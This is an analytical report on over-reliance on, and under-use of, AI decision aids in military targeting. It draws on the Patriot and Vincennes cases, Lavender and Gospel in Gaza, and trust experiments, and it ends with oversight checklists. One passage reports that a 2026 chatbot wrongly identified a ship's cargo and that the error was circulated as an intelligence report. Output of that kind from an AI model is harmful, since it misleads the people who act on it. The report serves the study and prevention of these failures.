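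There was even stronger reason to doubt the Tornado classification. Aircraft usually launch anti-radiation missiles, and Iraq's air force did not fly during the war, so almost any warning of such a missile was likely to be false. But a crew that had never been taught this could hardly be expected to work it out in a minute. They believed their lives were at stake, and given what they had been told, firing may have been reasonable. Most of the over-reliance lay with the people who set the criteria, the training and the firing rules. Kahn and colleagues likewise use Patriot as their example of an organisation building automation bias into its procedures, and contrast it with the US Navy's handling of its Aegis air-defence system.

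### The Chinese ship in 2026

The Patriot crew had one minute and no other source of information. In spring 2026, during the Iran war, US forces nearly acted on a false report about a slow-moving cargo ship, which should have been much easier to check. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

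According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a summary of CNN's reporting, an analyst at Special Operations Command put information related to the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this up in the usual format of an intelligence report and sent it out to others.

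The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

| Question | What the sources say | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| How close did it come? | Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two that aircraft were in the air | Who had approved the operation, and how much time was left |
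| What did the ship carry? | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | What the cargo was |
| Which system was it? | A chatbot whose answer drew on open and classified sources | Whether it was a commercial product or a government one |
| What did the analyst check? | The analyst circulated the false conclusion | Whether the analyst compared it with the manifest, and whether a colleague reviewed it |
| How did the error come to light? | Officials examined the report more closely just before the operation | What made them do so |

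The cause of the chatbot's mistake is also unclear. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination, meaning the model made up the claim. Three senators who asked for an investigation referred more cautiously to a "potential AI-hallucination", according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). The model might instead have misread an ambiguous manifest entry or repeated a mistake from one of its sources. The cause matters for prevention because a better model might not invent cargo but could still repeat a bad intercept.

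Whatever the cause, the analyst seems to have made an error of commission, but the people who planned the boarding could not have deliberately decided to trust a chatbot if they didn't know that one had produced the conclusion. They trusted an intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the report's familiar format apparently made it look like conventional analysis. Software had supplied that format too, although readers normally take it as a sign that an analyst has weighed the sources.

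The incident doesn't show that human review worked. Someone caught the error only after aircraft had taken off, and nobody can tell from the public accounts whether a required check exposed it or one official happened to be curious. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources knew of comparable earlier errors. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, so the account rests on anonymous sources whose motives the public doesn't know.

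### What language models add

Errors in a language model's text are often harder to spot than errors in image recognition. An analyst who doubts the label an image-recognition system has put on a vehicle can look at the vehicle in the image, and someone who knows the equipment will often see that a label is wrong. A false sentence about a ship's cargo looks much like a true one, and the evidence behind it may be spread over dozens of documents that the reader never sees.

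The mistakes also tend to be plausible. A language model generates text that fits its context, so if it is asked about a suspect ship in a war partly about nuclear weapons, an invented answer is likely to fit that suspicion. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, warns that users easily overlook such inventions because they tend to defer to automated aids. The usual defence, asking whether a report makes sense, works poorly against these errors.

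A language model's fluent writing may worsen over-reliance by conveying more confidence than the evidence supports. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. There is better evidence that people over-rely on language models, whatever the cause. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used a language model for diagnosis.

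Rewriting can also remove warning signs. An analyst's rough notes might read "possibly centrifuge parts, one source, check translation". A model asked to put them in standard format may write "the vessel is carrying centrifuge parts", so the next reader doesn't see the doubt. If two colleagues then summarise that report with their own chatbots, a commander may receive three documents that appear to corroborate one another but all come from the same note.

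Asking a model whether it is sure is a poor check because it can invent justifications too, so someone has to open the manifest. Newer models make fewer errors of this kind, but as a result an analyst may go months without seeing one and lose the habit of checking.

### Signs a supervisor can observe

A supervisor can look for several signs without special equipment:

- Approvals take less time than the evidence would. If a target folder holds eight minutes of relevant video and an analyst approves it after two, the analyst has not watched the video.
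- Reviewers reject fewer proposals than the aid's error rate would predict. If an independent sample has shown that 5 percent of proposals are wrong, a batch of 100 has less than a 1 percent chance of containing no errors. A reviewer who approves all 100 has almost certainly missed something.
- Nobody reports anything that the aid did not flag. When every new target for a month has come from the software's queue, the staff have probably stopped searching for themselves.
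- A reviewer cannot name any evidence for a decision apart from the aid's output. The supervisor should ask about a particular target from that day, because general questions invite the sort of answer the airline pilots gave.
- Each person believes that someone else did the checking. Asking the analyst, the targeting officer and the lawyer separately what they looked at themselves can reveal that all three read the same summary.
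- A report states a conclusion firmly, but its author cannot quickly produce the original document behind it or explain what part AI played in writing it.

Most of these signs of over-reliance have innocent explanations. An experienced analyst can recognise a familiar launcher in seconds, and a low rejection rate is normal if an earlier check has already removed most of the bad recommendations. A high rejection rate is weak evidence of careful review, since the reviewer may be rejecting good recommendations.

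The quickest way to check whether fast approvals are a sign of over-reliance is to give the original evidence for a few recent ones to an analyst who hasn't seen the aid's answer. If that analyst reaches the same conclusions, the fast approvals may reflect skill. If not, the supervisor should reopen the other approvals from the same shift, starting with any targets that nobody has struck yet.

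## Recognising under-use

Under-use is often harder to notice than over-reliance. If an analyst wrongly rejects an AI aid's identification of a missile launcher, no strike or inquiry follows. Unless the launcher fires, the headquarters may never learn that the aid was right.

### Why people reject aids that would help them

False alarms are a well-known cause of under-use. After a false alarm, people respond less to the next one, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Doubting an alert is reasonable if most are false, but muting them all means missing the real ones. In a study that Dzindolet and colleagues cite, publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the effect, but this remedy is appropriate only when the alarm is trustworthy.

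People also compare an aid's performance with their own, which they tend to overrate. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people won't use a more reliable aid more often until they think it outperforms them. MeriTalk reports tests by the Army Research Laboratory and the University of California, Santa Barbara, in which people preferred their own judgement even when an AI gave perfect advice and ignoring it hurt their results. Expertise may not help, as Hood (2023) found in a controlled study that people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms.

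Analysts are sometimes right to trust their own judgement over an AI aid. In the 18th Airborne Corps tests, for example, human analysts outperformed Maven.

Habit can also lead to under-use. In a study by Lee and Moray, people ran a simulated orange-juice plant and could control each part by hand or leave it to the automation. They rarely switched between the two during a session, even after a failure. An analyst who starts a shift by sorting images manually may likewise never turn to the aid.

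Fear of blame is a plausible cause of under-use, but it is harder to demonstrate. An officer who strikes civilians on the software's recommendation has to explain why they trusted it, while one who wrongly ignores a recommendation may never have to explain anything. In a headquarters where commanders question every rejected recommendation, officers instead have an incentive to accept them.

### The camouflaged-soldier experiments

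Around 2000, Mary Dzindolet, Linda Pierce, Hall Beck and colleagues studied under-use in a series of experiments connected with the Army Research Laboratory. Students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, for three-quarters of a second each. About half showed a camouflaged soldier. The researchers said that a computer program scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a person, and the program's output was either "present" or "absent".

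*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* also reports an experiment with 91 students, in which those with the aid saw its answer before giving their own. They made mistakes on 27 percent of the slides where the aid was wrong and 13 percent of those where it was right. Over-reliance was therefore more common than under-use, whether the aid was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time.

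In other experiments, students gave their answer before they saw the aid's. Afterwards, the researchers told some of them how many errors they and the aid had each made. Every student then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count in ten randomly chosen trials, with a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer. Even among students who knew that the aid had done far better, 81 percent chose their own answers. In a similar study, 67 percent ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

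These figures probably overstate how often a soldier would reject a useful warning. A student who was right 80 percent of the time and turned down an aid that was right 90 percent of the time gave up only 50 cents on average. The choice also raised a question of fairness because it determined whose work would earn the reward. In one experiment, about 17 percent of the students with an automated aid and 44 percent of those with a human helper wrote that they felt obliged to rely on themselves. Another 23 percent of participants in one of the experiments said they trusted the aid less than themselves.

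Before the task, the students expected the aid to make about 14 errors on 200 slides and a human helper to make about 46. Because they expected so few errors from the aid, even a good one was likely to disappoint them.

Some of an aid's errors look stupid to a human. A program that searches for contrast might mark a shadow as a soldier, or miss a man standing in plain view. Someone who sees this may conclude that the program is also useless on images that people find difficult, although software may handle those easily.

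*The role of trust in automation reliance* describes three further studies with the same kind of task. Students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. A student who knows that shadows confuse the aid can discount its answer on shadowy slides and still use it on the rest. But an explanation doesn't make an aid more accurate, and it could raise trust in a bad aid as easily as in a good one.

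Showing students how much better the aid was doing, after each slide or at the end, also reduced the number who refused it.

### What military personnel trust

The students had little at stake, and their views may differ from those of people who would use such systems in war. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine scenarios about an imagined AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which varied several features of the technology at random to estimate how much each one mattered. Lushenko's summary of the work for the Modern War Institute, *Trust but Verify*, reports a sample of nearly 100 officers.

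On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for the least precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. Trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a human. It fell to 0.47 when the scenario involved the greatest harm to civilians.

Most of this distrust looks like good judgement. Trusting a system less because it is inaccurate is not algorithm aversion, which would appear as distrust that no amount of accuracy could reduce. One officer came close to that, saying "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but also accepted that AI was a big part of the future.

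International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, almost as much as moving from the lowest to the highest precision did. Regulation might lead to better testing, but Lushenko also suggests that broad oversight could spread accountability for civilian deaths. Officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI also trusted it more, and he thinks such approval may help shield commanders from blame. That statistical link was weak, and the ratings can't show whether concern about blame explains it.

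In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets were more trusting than the senior officers, even of less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. A headquarters could therefore have colonels who ignore an aid and lieutenants who trust it too much. However, neither survey involved observing anyone use a real aid, and the senior officers were a convenience sample.

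A study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel came closer to an actual targeting decision. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting aid, ran two experiments and found no automation bias. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the aid. The gap was larger when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

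That result doesn't establish how people behave in a busy headquarters. The study cites reports of Israeli operators approving targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. A reader of Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, quoted that passage and wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because they were under scrutiny. And the preference for human sources counts as under-use only if the aid would have been at least as accurate as the intelligence officers.

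### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, whose radar correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed. The captain fired after his crew told him it was a fighter descending towards the ship.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the airfield. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), about seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain had less than five minutes' notice of the possible threat, while he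 was also directing the surface battle.

The crew misidentified the aircraft early on. An operator picked up a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. The code appeared only once or twice, and the main radar system never showed it. The operator's equipment kept receiving signals from the area around the airfield unless someone adjusted it by hand, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that the contact might be an airliner, but the rest of the team continued to identify it as an F-14.

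When the airliner was about 12 to 15 miles away, the sailor who relayed track information reported that it was losing altitude. His own console would have shown it steadily climbing. Three other crew members shared his belief, although they may not have reached it independently. The officer in charge of air defence passed the report to the captain without checking the console in front of him. He later testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable, and not to data. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

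A sailor on the Vincennes believed that an F-14 was ignoring repeated warnings and closing on his ship. He broke in on the communications circuit whenever he could, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. A Navy medical team suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story rejects or misperceives information that conflicts with it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, also pointed to "task fixation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

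Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as a case of bias against automation. They write that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft in ascent and that the crew failed to recognise this. The altitude reading fits their account, since it was correct, available and unused. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis was never meant to identify an aircraft's type. If so, there was no "civilian" label for the crew to reject. The crew also put too much faith in one piece of electronic evidence, the military code, which is closer to over-reliance.

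Others put more weight on the display. The captain and his senior officers followed the battle on four large screens that could not show live altitude, so they had to pick it out from other data on a smaller console. Crowe recommended showing on the large screens whether a contact was ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. The display explanation is incomplete too, because the sailor who reported the descent had the correct altitude on his own console.

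The commanders who reviewed the investigation disagreed about whether correct altitude information would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, the head of CENTCOM, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because a climbing aircraft could still have attacked and this one had not answered any warnings. Either way, nothing suggests that the crew ignored the altitude because they distrusted Aegis, so urging them to trust the system more would probably not have helped.

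### Telling under-use from a justified override

Counting how often an analyst overrides an aid, or rejects its recommendations, isn't enough to determine whether the overrides were mistakes. Suppose an aid makes 200 recommendations, 180 of them right, and two analysts each reject 20. A very good analyst might reject exactly the 20 wrong ones, while one who rejects recommendations at random would reject about 18 right ones and two wrong ones.

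To distinguish under-use from justified overrides, a supervisor needs to know how many of the rejected recommendations were right. Dzindolet and colleagues could measure under-use because they knew which photographs contained a soldier. A headquarters rarely knows the right answer, and it learns even less about rejected targets than about accepted ones because there is no strike to assess. It can keep a sample of the rejected sites under surveillance or have a second analyst review them blind, as with fast approvals. If 15 of 20 rejected recommendations turn out to have been right, staff probably should have given the aid more attention, but if only two were right, the overrides were valuable.

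An analyst can be justified in rejecting a recommendation that turns out to be correct. If a wrong strike is 20 times worse than a missed target, a recommendation to strike needs a 95 percent chance of being right before the analyst should act on it. At 90 percent, the analyst is right not to recommend an immediate strike, but is under-using the aid if they also refuse to look further.

When an analyst rejects a recommendation from the aid, the supervisor should find out why and what the analyst did next. Someone else can verify a specific reason such as "The vehicle is too short to carry that missile", but not a general complaint such as "The software is always wrong". Another warning sign is a jump in rejections after one embarrassing error, when the aid's measured accuracy hasn't changed. Staff may also be under-using the aid if they accept a claim from a colleague that they would reject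 from the aid on the same evidence. These signs justify a check rather than a reprimand, because experienced staff may notice that an aid has started to fail in new terrain before anyone has measured it.

### Whether under-use is the safer mistake

Under-use can lead to deaths. A crew that ignores a correct missile warning may die, and a launcher may fire on a city if an analyst dismisses the aid's correct detection of it. An aid can also warn of civilians, which is the basis for the claim that AI could have spotted the school in Minab. Dzindolet and colleagues mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems, and they predicted in 2001 that under-use might be the bigger problem in combat. They suggested that over-reliance might not exist among such motivated soldiers, but the Patriot accidents two years later showed that it does.

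A common reply is that a commander who mistakenly holds back can often strike later with better evidence, but nobody can undo a mistaken strike. Shereshevsky points out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armed forces often refrain. He also gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. A force with that many targets loses less by passing over a doubtful one, since it can use the same aircraft and munitions elsewhere.

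This reply is strong when waiting keeps the choice open, as it often does when the target is a building, but weaker when a missile is already in flight. A missed warning can then be as impossible to undo as a mistaken strike.

A decision aid can also support caution about striking, which is different from caution about AI. Aboard the *Vincennes*, the altitude reading that the crew failed to use was a reason to hold fire. If a wrong strike is 20 times worse than a missed target, a warning that the target is civilian needs only about a 5 percent chance of being right to justify holding back. Staff who dismiss such a warning because the software is often wrong are demanding as much proof to hold fire as they would need to strike.

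## Recognising organisational abuse

Analysts who approve every AI recommendation, or ignore them all, may be reacting to a decision that someone several ranks above them made before the shift began. The same decision can cause both over-reliance and under-use.

| Decision | How it can cause over-reliance | How it can cause under-use |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving people only the tasks that the software can't do | An analyst who only confirms labels loses the skill to spot a bad one | An analyst who never sees the software's evidence has no reason to believe a surprising but correct warning |
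| Setting a daily number of targets | Every rejected proposal puts the analyst further behind | Staff skip the aid's warnings about civilians, which don't count towards the number |
| Lowering the confidence threshold | Reviewers still expect the accuracy they saw at the old setting | False alarms multiply until the staff mute them |
| Shortening review time | The analyst accepts a label without opening the second camera view | The analyst rejects any proposal that takes long to understand |
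| Cutting the staff who check | Nobody left has separate evidence | Nobody reaches the bottom half of the queue, which includes a real launcher |

Each of these decisions is sometimes justified. For example, a headquarters can reasonably lower the threshold if it only wants to know where to point a camera. Such a decision becomes abuse when nobody has asked whether the reviewers can still do their job.

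In December 2024, The Washington Post reported a real example of a flood of alerts. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and Israeli software could not distinguish their calls from ordinary talk about fruit. "Do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" one person asked. An analyst who stops listening to such calls will miss the ones about bombs.

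### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. Israel's air force then used up much of its bank of vetted targets within days, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) in the New York Times. Two systems helped intelligence officers find more targets. Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, points analysts to buildings and other objects that may have a military use, while Lavender covers people.

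*‘Lavender’* (+972 Magazine, 2024) reports what six Israeli intelligence officers said about the AI system of that name. By their account, it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 percent had links to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

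For supposed junior militants, the only remaining check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A senior officer identified as B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human" except as a stamp of approval. His check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had passed his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. In those cases, a male voice on the line would have seemed to confirm that Lavender had identified the right person.

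Checking a sample was sensible. If the sample contained 300 names, the true figure was probably between 86 and 93 percent. But that result applied only to the threshold, the definition of a militant and the wartime conditions at the time of the check, and the sources describe changes in all three. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. At times they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the system began to mark police and civil defence workers. Phones also kept changing hands as people fled.

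A hypothetical example shows how much lowering the threshold can matter. Suppose a system marks 10,000 people as militants at a threshold of 80, and 90 percent of them are militants. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds another 10,000 people, of whom 60 percent are militants. The full list is now 75 percent correct, but the extra targets for a slow day all come from the added names, 40 percent of which are wrong.

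B. said commanders shouted at his team to bring them more targets. An earlier investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, quotes a source from the military's AI-based targeting division as saying "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate." Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said intelligence had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 the new targeting division produced 100 in a day. Five officers told Kingsley that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day.

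The army also raised its limits on civilian deaths. +972's sources said it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Kingsley found an order from the afternoon of 7 October that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers could sometimes risk five civilians, and only rarely ten or more.

### What the Israeli military answered

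The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this account. In April 2024 they told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) said that an analyst must independently examine the basis of any suggestion, that an authorised officer must then approve the target, and that staff may not rely on either system alone. According to the statement, an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the likely harm to civilians from that particular attack.

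Part of the disagreement is about what to call the software. +972 obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that staff rank the results and set the threshold. If he was describing Lavender, then Lavender did make predictions about people.

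More importantly, the military describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be accurate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

### What later reporting added

The Washington Post found that analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender. Before the war, they needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources or analysts to confirm a Lavender prediction. The military cut that to one when the war began. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people with no confirmation. One person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

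That person called the first cut acceptable in a war, but added, "The problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work." A calculation supports this distinction between cutting some of the work and cutting all of it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 marked people are civilians, and that each independent check catches 90 percent of the mistakes. Two checks leave one civilian on the list, one check leaves ten, and no check leaves all 100. Going from one check to none therefore adds 90 mistakes, ten times as many as going from two checks to one.

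Senior commanders could not make up for missing checks, because the reports they received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One former official doubted that even the people writing the reports always knew which it was. The officers who planned to board the Chinese ship in 2026 had the same problem.

Under a commander who championed AI, Unit 8200 had also cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to the technology. An internal audit found that some of its Arabic-language software misunderstood key slang, the sort of error those specialists could have caught. US staff cuts before the Iran war may also have removed people who could catch AI errors.

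Two former senior commanders told the Post that the emphasis on technology helped Hamas to achieve surprise on 7 October. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. The former commanders were judging in hindsight, and intelligence services failed to heed warnings long before AI. Still, analysts in the unit had once been free to bypass their superiors, and the former commanders said this custom had eroded.

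Kingsley describes another decision aid, which estimated how many civilians a strike would endanger. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, used phone signals to estimate what share of residents remained in each, and typically assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel when it struck a house on the edge of Gaza City in November 2023. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. If a tenth of the neighbourhood's residents had remained, the formula would have estimated that fewer than two people were inside. Surviving relatives said that there were 52, because displaced family members had moved in, and that at least 42 died.

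US special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to check more buildings by drone. According to internal assessments, there was little or no response for at least several weeks. Eleven officers said that the military rarely tried to count civilian deaths in its post-strike reviews. Without those counts, the staff who relied on the model had almost no way to learn how wrong it was.

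### Review time and the rules of engagement

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) conclude that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". Citing the Post's investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept in their rules of engagement.

The Post's range of three minutes to five hours is evidence against 20-second reviews being normal throughout the army. But the same investigation supports +972's claim that some targets got no check beyond their sex. At least eight officers told Kingsley that verification varied between units. Some units would confirm that a man was a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. In others, three officers said, a listing in Lavender was enough. Very short reviews probably happened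 in some units early in the war, without being standard everywhere.

Kahn and colleagues are more convincing about the importance of the rules. Suppose officers carry out 100 strikes on men marked by Lavender, ten of whom are really civilians, and each strike may also kill up to 15 bystanders. The rules then permit up to 1,510 civilian deaths. If Lavender made no mistakes, the ten wrong strikes would not happen, but the ceiling would still be 1,350. With the same errors and a limit of five bystanders per strike, it would be 510. These figures are limits, not estimates of actual deaths, but they show that a perfect system would have protected far fewer civilians than a stricter rule.

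The software still mattered because it multiplied the effect of the rules. The army could not have compiled a list of thousands of junior militants by hand. "Because of the system, the targets never end," one officer told +972. A limit of 15 has much worse consequences when it applies to a list that long than when it applies to a few dozen senior commanders.

### Telling operator bias from command policy

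+972's sources said they were in effect asked to treat Lavender's output as an order, and an officer who obeys an order is not showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues likewise regard uncritical acceptance as human error unless procedures tell operators to follow recommendations without thinking critically.

An investigator can test for organisational abuse by asking what would have happened to an analyst who stopped to check the output. If the rules required a check, the analyst had the time and evidence to make it, and superiors would have supported a rejection, then skipping it suggests automation bias or carelessness. If the rules required the analyst to accept the output, or the schedule left no time to question it, the failure lies in command policy. The answer affects the remedy, because training on automation bias won't help an analyst who returns to the same orders.

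An organisation can also turn bias into policy. B. said that his colleagues checked targets more thoroughly at first, found that Lavender was usually right, and then checked only that the target was a man. They began checking less because people ordinarily become less vigilant when an aid is reliable, and the army then made the reduced check its protocol.

Policy can also bias analysts towards accepting a system's recommendations. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out that analysts who wrongly override a system can expect personal blame, while those who accept a bad recommendation can blame the AI. If superiors also reward a high number of approved targets, analysts have two reasons to agree with the software and little reason to question it.

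The military told the New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. If so, the units that accepted a listing as proof were breaking the rules and nobody stopped them. That would be a failure of supervision rather than of written policy, so responsibility would still extend above the analyst.

### Twenty people in place of 2,000

A smaller staff can indicate efficiency or missing checks. The US 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-response force, helped to develop Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Its cell of about 20 people matched one of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), the 2003 cell is widely seen as the most efficient in US military history.

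Probasco studied how the Army built the system, and her comparison does not include an error rate for either cell or a list of what the 2,000 people did. Many of them probably moved data from one system to another. She describes the manual process as inefficient and open to error, so replacing that work was an improvement. Others may have watched a building for a day, telephoned a nearby unit, translated an intercept or corrected an old record. Software can help with some of those jobs, but the cell loses a check if nobody does them.

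Suppose that only 100 of the 2,000 people in the old cell examined evidence, and that ten of the 20 in the new cell do. If both cells handle the same number of targets, each checker now has ten times as many to check. Better software may make up the difference when checking means comparing images, but not when it means watching a building for a day.

The exercises ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, so they could show how fast the cell was, but not how often it would hit the wrong building in a city. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by how efficient the targeting was. This kept the developers focused on something useful, but a cell would also look efficient if it approved every proposal.

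Some evidence suggests that the smaller cell was alert. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Unlike most of Maven's 100,000 users, they had developers close at hand.

Army leaders hoped that Maven would let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people had to make them all, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That may be enough to dismiss an obvious false alarm, but hardly enough to establish who is inside a house.

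### When speed is a military necessity

Slow decisions can also kill people. On 7 October, Israeli towns were under attack, rockets were falling, and the country's leaders feared an invasion from Lebanon. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that the faster Israel can find and destroy enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. An intelligence officer who defended the use of Lavender told +972 that in war there is no time to investigate every target.

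B. also said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger distort judgement, and software may score people more consistently. But people in the same state of mind chose the threshold and the limit on civilian deaths, so using Lavender did not take their emotions out of the decision.

How much time pressure can justify depends on its cause. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish a shortage of time inherent in the situation from one that commanders create by making people keep pace with a machine. A missile warning leaves only minutes whatever the headquarters does, and a crew preparing to fire a rocket may leave little more. A junior militant at home with his family usually poses no immediate threat. One of +972's sources said that the army stopped mass strikes on such men after a week or two, mainly to save bombs for a possible war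 with Hezbollah.

Fast vetting also did not always lead to a fast strike. At least eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the attack. In one case, intelligence officers had last checked on a money changer seven hours before the air force struck. He had since left, and the strike killed two women. A delay that long leaves time for a longer check and makes a check just before the strike even more necessary.

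In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) defend friction in targeting because it gives people room to verify, doubt and weigh the law. A call to another agency gives them that room, but copying coordinates between screens by hand does not, so commanders who want speed should remove the copying first.

### Questions to ask before deployment

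A plan can reveal organisational abuse before anyone uses the system. The reviewer should ask for figures and names, since a promise that "a human will approve every target" contains neither.

- What evidence will the approver have that the software did not use? If there is none, the approver can confirm only that the software said what it said.
- What happens if the number of proposals doubles? The plan should add reviewers or let the queue grow. If it does neither, each review will get shorter.
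- Who can lower the confidence threshold, and who must then take a new sample? An accuracy figure from the old setting doesn't cover the added targets.
- How will superiors judge the analysts? If the only number they see is approved targets, ask what happens to someone who rejects half of a day's proposals.
- Which jobs will disappear, and which of them involved noticing mistakes? Someone should interview the people who do those jobs before they leave.
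- Will the commander be able to see which findings came from software and which from people?
- Which targets would escape if the review took an hour longer? Those may need a faster procedure. The others don't.
- Who will find out after a strike whether the target and the estimate of civilians were right, and who can suspend the system if they keep being wrong?

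## Preventing deliberate misuse

Some people deliberately misuse a decision aid, either by using it for something the rules forbid or by citing its output to justify a decision they made for other reasons. Training on automation bias won't stop them, but a headquarters can limit what they can do with the aid and keep records that expose misuse.

### Using a system for an unapproved purpose

Suppose an army approves a model only for counting vehicles at enemy depots, and an officer who knows this uses it to choose individual vehicles to strike. The model may count accurately but still mistake a bus for a troop carrier. The misuse would be visible in the model's logs, as requests about single vehicles, and in target folders, which should not contain its output.

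The main control is a written purpose specific enough to exclude some uses. "Support to operations" is too broad to do this. The headquarters can then limit access so that the model's output doesn't reach the targeting queue, and require separate approval for each new use. Approval has to be quick in an emergency, because an officer who faces a six-month wait during a war has a strong reason not to ask for it.

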